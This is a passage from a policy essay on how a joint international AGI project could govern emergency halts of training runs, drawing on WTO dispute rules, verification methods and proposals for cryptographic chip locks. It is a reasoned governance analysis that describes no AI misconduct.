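A stricter panel would lift more halts that are pretexts, but also more genuine ones. Suppose members impose 100 halts, of which 70 are genuine and 30 are pretexts. A lenient test upholds 90% of the genuine halts and 30% of the pretexts, while a strict test upholds 60% and 10%. These figures are invented because nobody has data on such halts.

| | Genuine halts upheld | Genuine halts lifted | Pretexts upheld | Pretexts lifted |
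|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Strict test | 42 | 28 | 3 | 27 |

The strict test stops six more pretexts but also lifts 21 more genuine halts. It is therefore better only if tolerating a pretext does more than 3.5 times (21/6) as much harm as lifting a genuine halt.

Which test is better depends heavily on how common pretexts are. With the same error rates and a share *g* of genuine halts, the strict test is better when P/G is greater than 1.5 × *g*/(1 − *g*). This means a pretext must do more than 1.5 times as much harm as lifting a genuine halt if half of all halts are genuine, and more than 13.5 times as much if 90% are.

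The choice of test could also change how often members try a pretext. If the lenient test led them to attempt 60 pretexts instead of 30, it would uphold 18 of them, 15 more than the strict test. The threshold would then fall from 3.5 to 1.4. But a strict test might discourage members from reporting genuine dangers, and the table does not include those missing warnings.

The harm from lifting a genuine halt is hard to compare with the harm from tolerating a pretext. Many genuine halts will turn out to be false alarms, so lifting one will often do no harm, though occasionally it could be disastrous. The harm from a pretext depends mostly on how long it lasts. At the WTO's speed that could be years, but under the draft clause a pretext that passed the first ruling would face another within 60 days. This favours a lenient standard at first and a stricter one for extensions. By then the project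 will have run more tests, so the stricter panel should also make fewer mistakes about genuine halts.

The calculation treats every halt as either genuine or a pretext, but the halt before the contract vote was well founded and probably also self-interested. Counting it as a tolerated pretext would overstate the harm done by leniency, because the halt benefited the project.

### Who has to prove what

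The SPS Agreement puts the initial burden of proof on the complainant, whereas under GATT's older exception for health measures, the state defending the measure must prove that it qualifies.

The draft clause starts close to the SPS rule and moves towards the GATT one. For the initial 30 days, the halting member must supply its evidence and plan, but the others must persuade the panel that it has failed to meet a condition. They bear this burden because an early warning may be only a day old and the contractor probably holds most of the relevant data. At each extension, the halting member must persuade the panel, because it has had time to investigate. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the halt therefore survives the first ruling but is not extended.

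This works only if neither side gains by hiding evidence. In the hormone case, the complainants withheld the MGA data and suffered no disadvantage. An AI panel should assume that any results a contractor withholds would support the halt, and that a member refusing inspection is hiding something comparable. The panel could let only its experts see commercial secrets.

In its first review, the panel should also check only whether the member's evidence is respectable and its reasoning coherent, which is the kind of check the 2008 hormone ruling allows. A panel can do this in 30 days, but it probably can't do much more in that time.

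Milder alternatives to a halt need a different rule. The members who want to resume should have to name an alternative, but not to prove that it works, because they may be unable to do the research. In the salmon case, nobody had properly compared the alternatives, and Canada's claim failed. Assigning the comparison to the safety team avoids that problem, provided the team is independent of the contractor.

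### Whether the halt stands during the review

The clause could instead let work continue until the panel had ruled. This could be reasonable for minor risks, but it would defeat the purpose of an emergency halt. Serious harm from continuing might be irreversible, whereas developers can usually resume a stopped run without losing the work already done, because they routinely save copies of a model during training.

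A delay still reduces the project's lead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a similar lead, the project would lose about a seventh of it in a 30-day halt and more than 40% in a halt with one full extension. Members could also take turns calling halts. Nine founders, each making a separate accusation, could stop work for nine months even if they lost all nine cases. The clause should therefore require new evidence for each new halt. For perhaps a year after losing a case, a member could also need a second member's support for its next halt.

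The panel also needs to rule on time. If the halt ended on day 30 without a ruling, members who wanted to resume could obstruct the panel, for instance by refusing to appoint its judges. If the halt continued until a ruling, the halting member would have a reason to obstruct the panel. The project should therefore appoint the panel before any dispute, and judges should stay in office until their replacements arrive. If one side still causes a delay, the halt should end or continue as the other side prefers until the panel rules.

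### When there is no comparable work at home

The panel will often have little to compare under the consistency condition, because some founders may have no large training runs of their own. The panel should treat the absence of such runs as neutral. It does not show that the member is sincere, but a country should not need its own AI industry to raise a danger.

The member's other actions can provide a partial comparison. It may have voted for an earlier run after similar test results, or its own government may use a model that shows the same behaviour. The member could also promise to do no comparable work at home during the halt, which would give inspectors something to check even if it had done no such work before.

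Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection. Remote methods are less reliable. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when training is spread across several providers.

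Even a promise that inspectors can check is little sacrifice for a member that never intended to train a large model. Under Forethought's design, the founders other than the US would hold, on average, less than 2% of the equity each. If losses are shared in proportion to equity, such a founder could impose an expensive delay and bear very little of the loss. A deposit, refundable if the panel upheld the halt, would discourage halts on a pretext. But it would have to be small enough for a poorer member with a genuine concern to afford, so it would only partly solve the problem.

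### Proposals for halting AI with keys

Several authors have proposed giving states cryptographic keys, secret codes they could use to approve or block AI work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described an early version, which it called speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It compared shared control over large training runs to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The aim was to make it harder for one actor to do something with massive consequences for everyone else, but if every key is required, any single keyholder can also block the work.

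Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss this problem in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their design, a secure processor attached to each AI chip enforces an agreed set of rules. Major states must all sign each update to the rules, and an update expires after a set time, such as three months. If no new update arrives, the chips lock. To prevent one state from locking the chips by refusing to sign, a majority of the signing states can extend the existing update. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each state keep this veto, on the ground that AI development could affect everyone's survival and should need the consent of all major stakeholders.

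Under the majority rule, five of nine founders could keep the chips running, so no member could impose a halt alone. Under the veto, a single member could stop work indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states commit to using such a system only against genuine threats to international security, but their design has no test for judging a refusal to sign.

Their keys could be combined with the draft clause. The chips would normally need all nine signatures, but once a panel had ended a halt, five would be enough. But the updates would have to expire much sooner. If each lasted three months, a state that refused to sign might not stop a dangerous run for almost three months.

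*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" with a similar delay. Each chip could perform a fixed number of calculations before it needed a new licence, and authorities could refuse to renew the licence because of current risk levels, legal status or a failure to follow safety protocols. The proposal at least gives grounds for refusal, unlike a bare veto. But "current risk levels" could cover almost any pretext unless the authorities also had to produce evidence.

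The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues gives each member of its Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions. Because the treaty already bans the largest training runs, a member could use the veto to block either new restrictions or the loosening of existing ones. In a joint project that is already training models, a veto over continuing could only halt the work.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a simpler method for an American project, in which the US President could order an immediate halt alone. The data centres would be cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch, so the President would give the order to a designated person inside the project. This isolation would also make it hard to give foreign leaders kill switches they could operate from abroad. The paper mentions a diplomatic crisis with a rival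 state as one possible reason to halt. Under the draft clause, such a crisis would justify a halt only if it made a specific harm from the work more likely.

The same proposal includes planned checkpoints at which the project would consider pausing, such as before a model's main training and before the later stage that refines its behaviour. These would suit a joint project because members could object before the most expensive work began, and a member that stayed silent at a checkpoint but halted the run a week later would have to explain what it had learned since.

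Finke thinks a treaty is easier to enforce when states can halt AI development by withholding keys. This arrangement works less well if a state wants a pause for its own benefit. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had secretly disabled the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. Finke also notes that someone could deliberately cause AI incidents to keep restrictions in place. Before granting an extension, a panel should therefore have any decisive test repeated by people the halting member did not choose.

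Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a state fails to respond. A government paralysed by an election crisis could stop the project by accident if it failed to use its key. The draft clause avoids this because only a written notice starts a halt, and a key system could avoid it too by treating silence as consent after two days. Ansari also cites an estimate that enforcement built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Until then, each founder could station an officer at the project's data centres with authority to stop the work once that founder had given notice.
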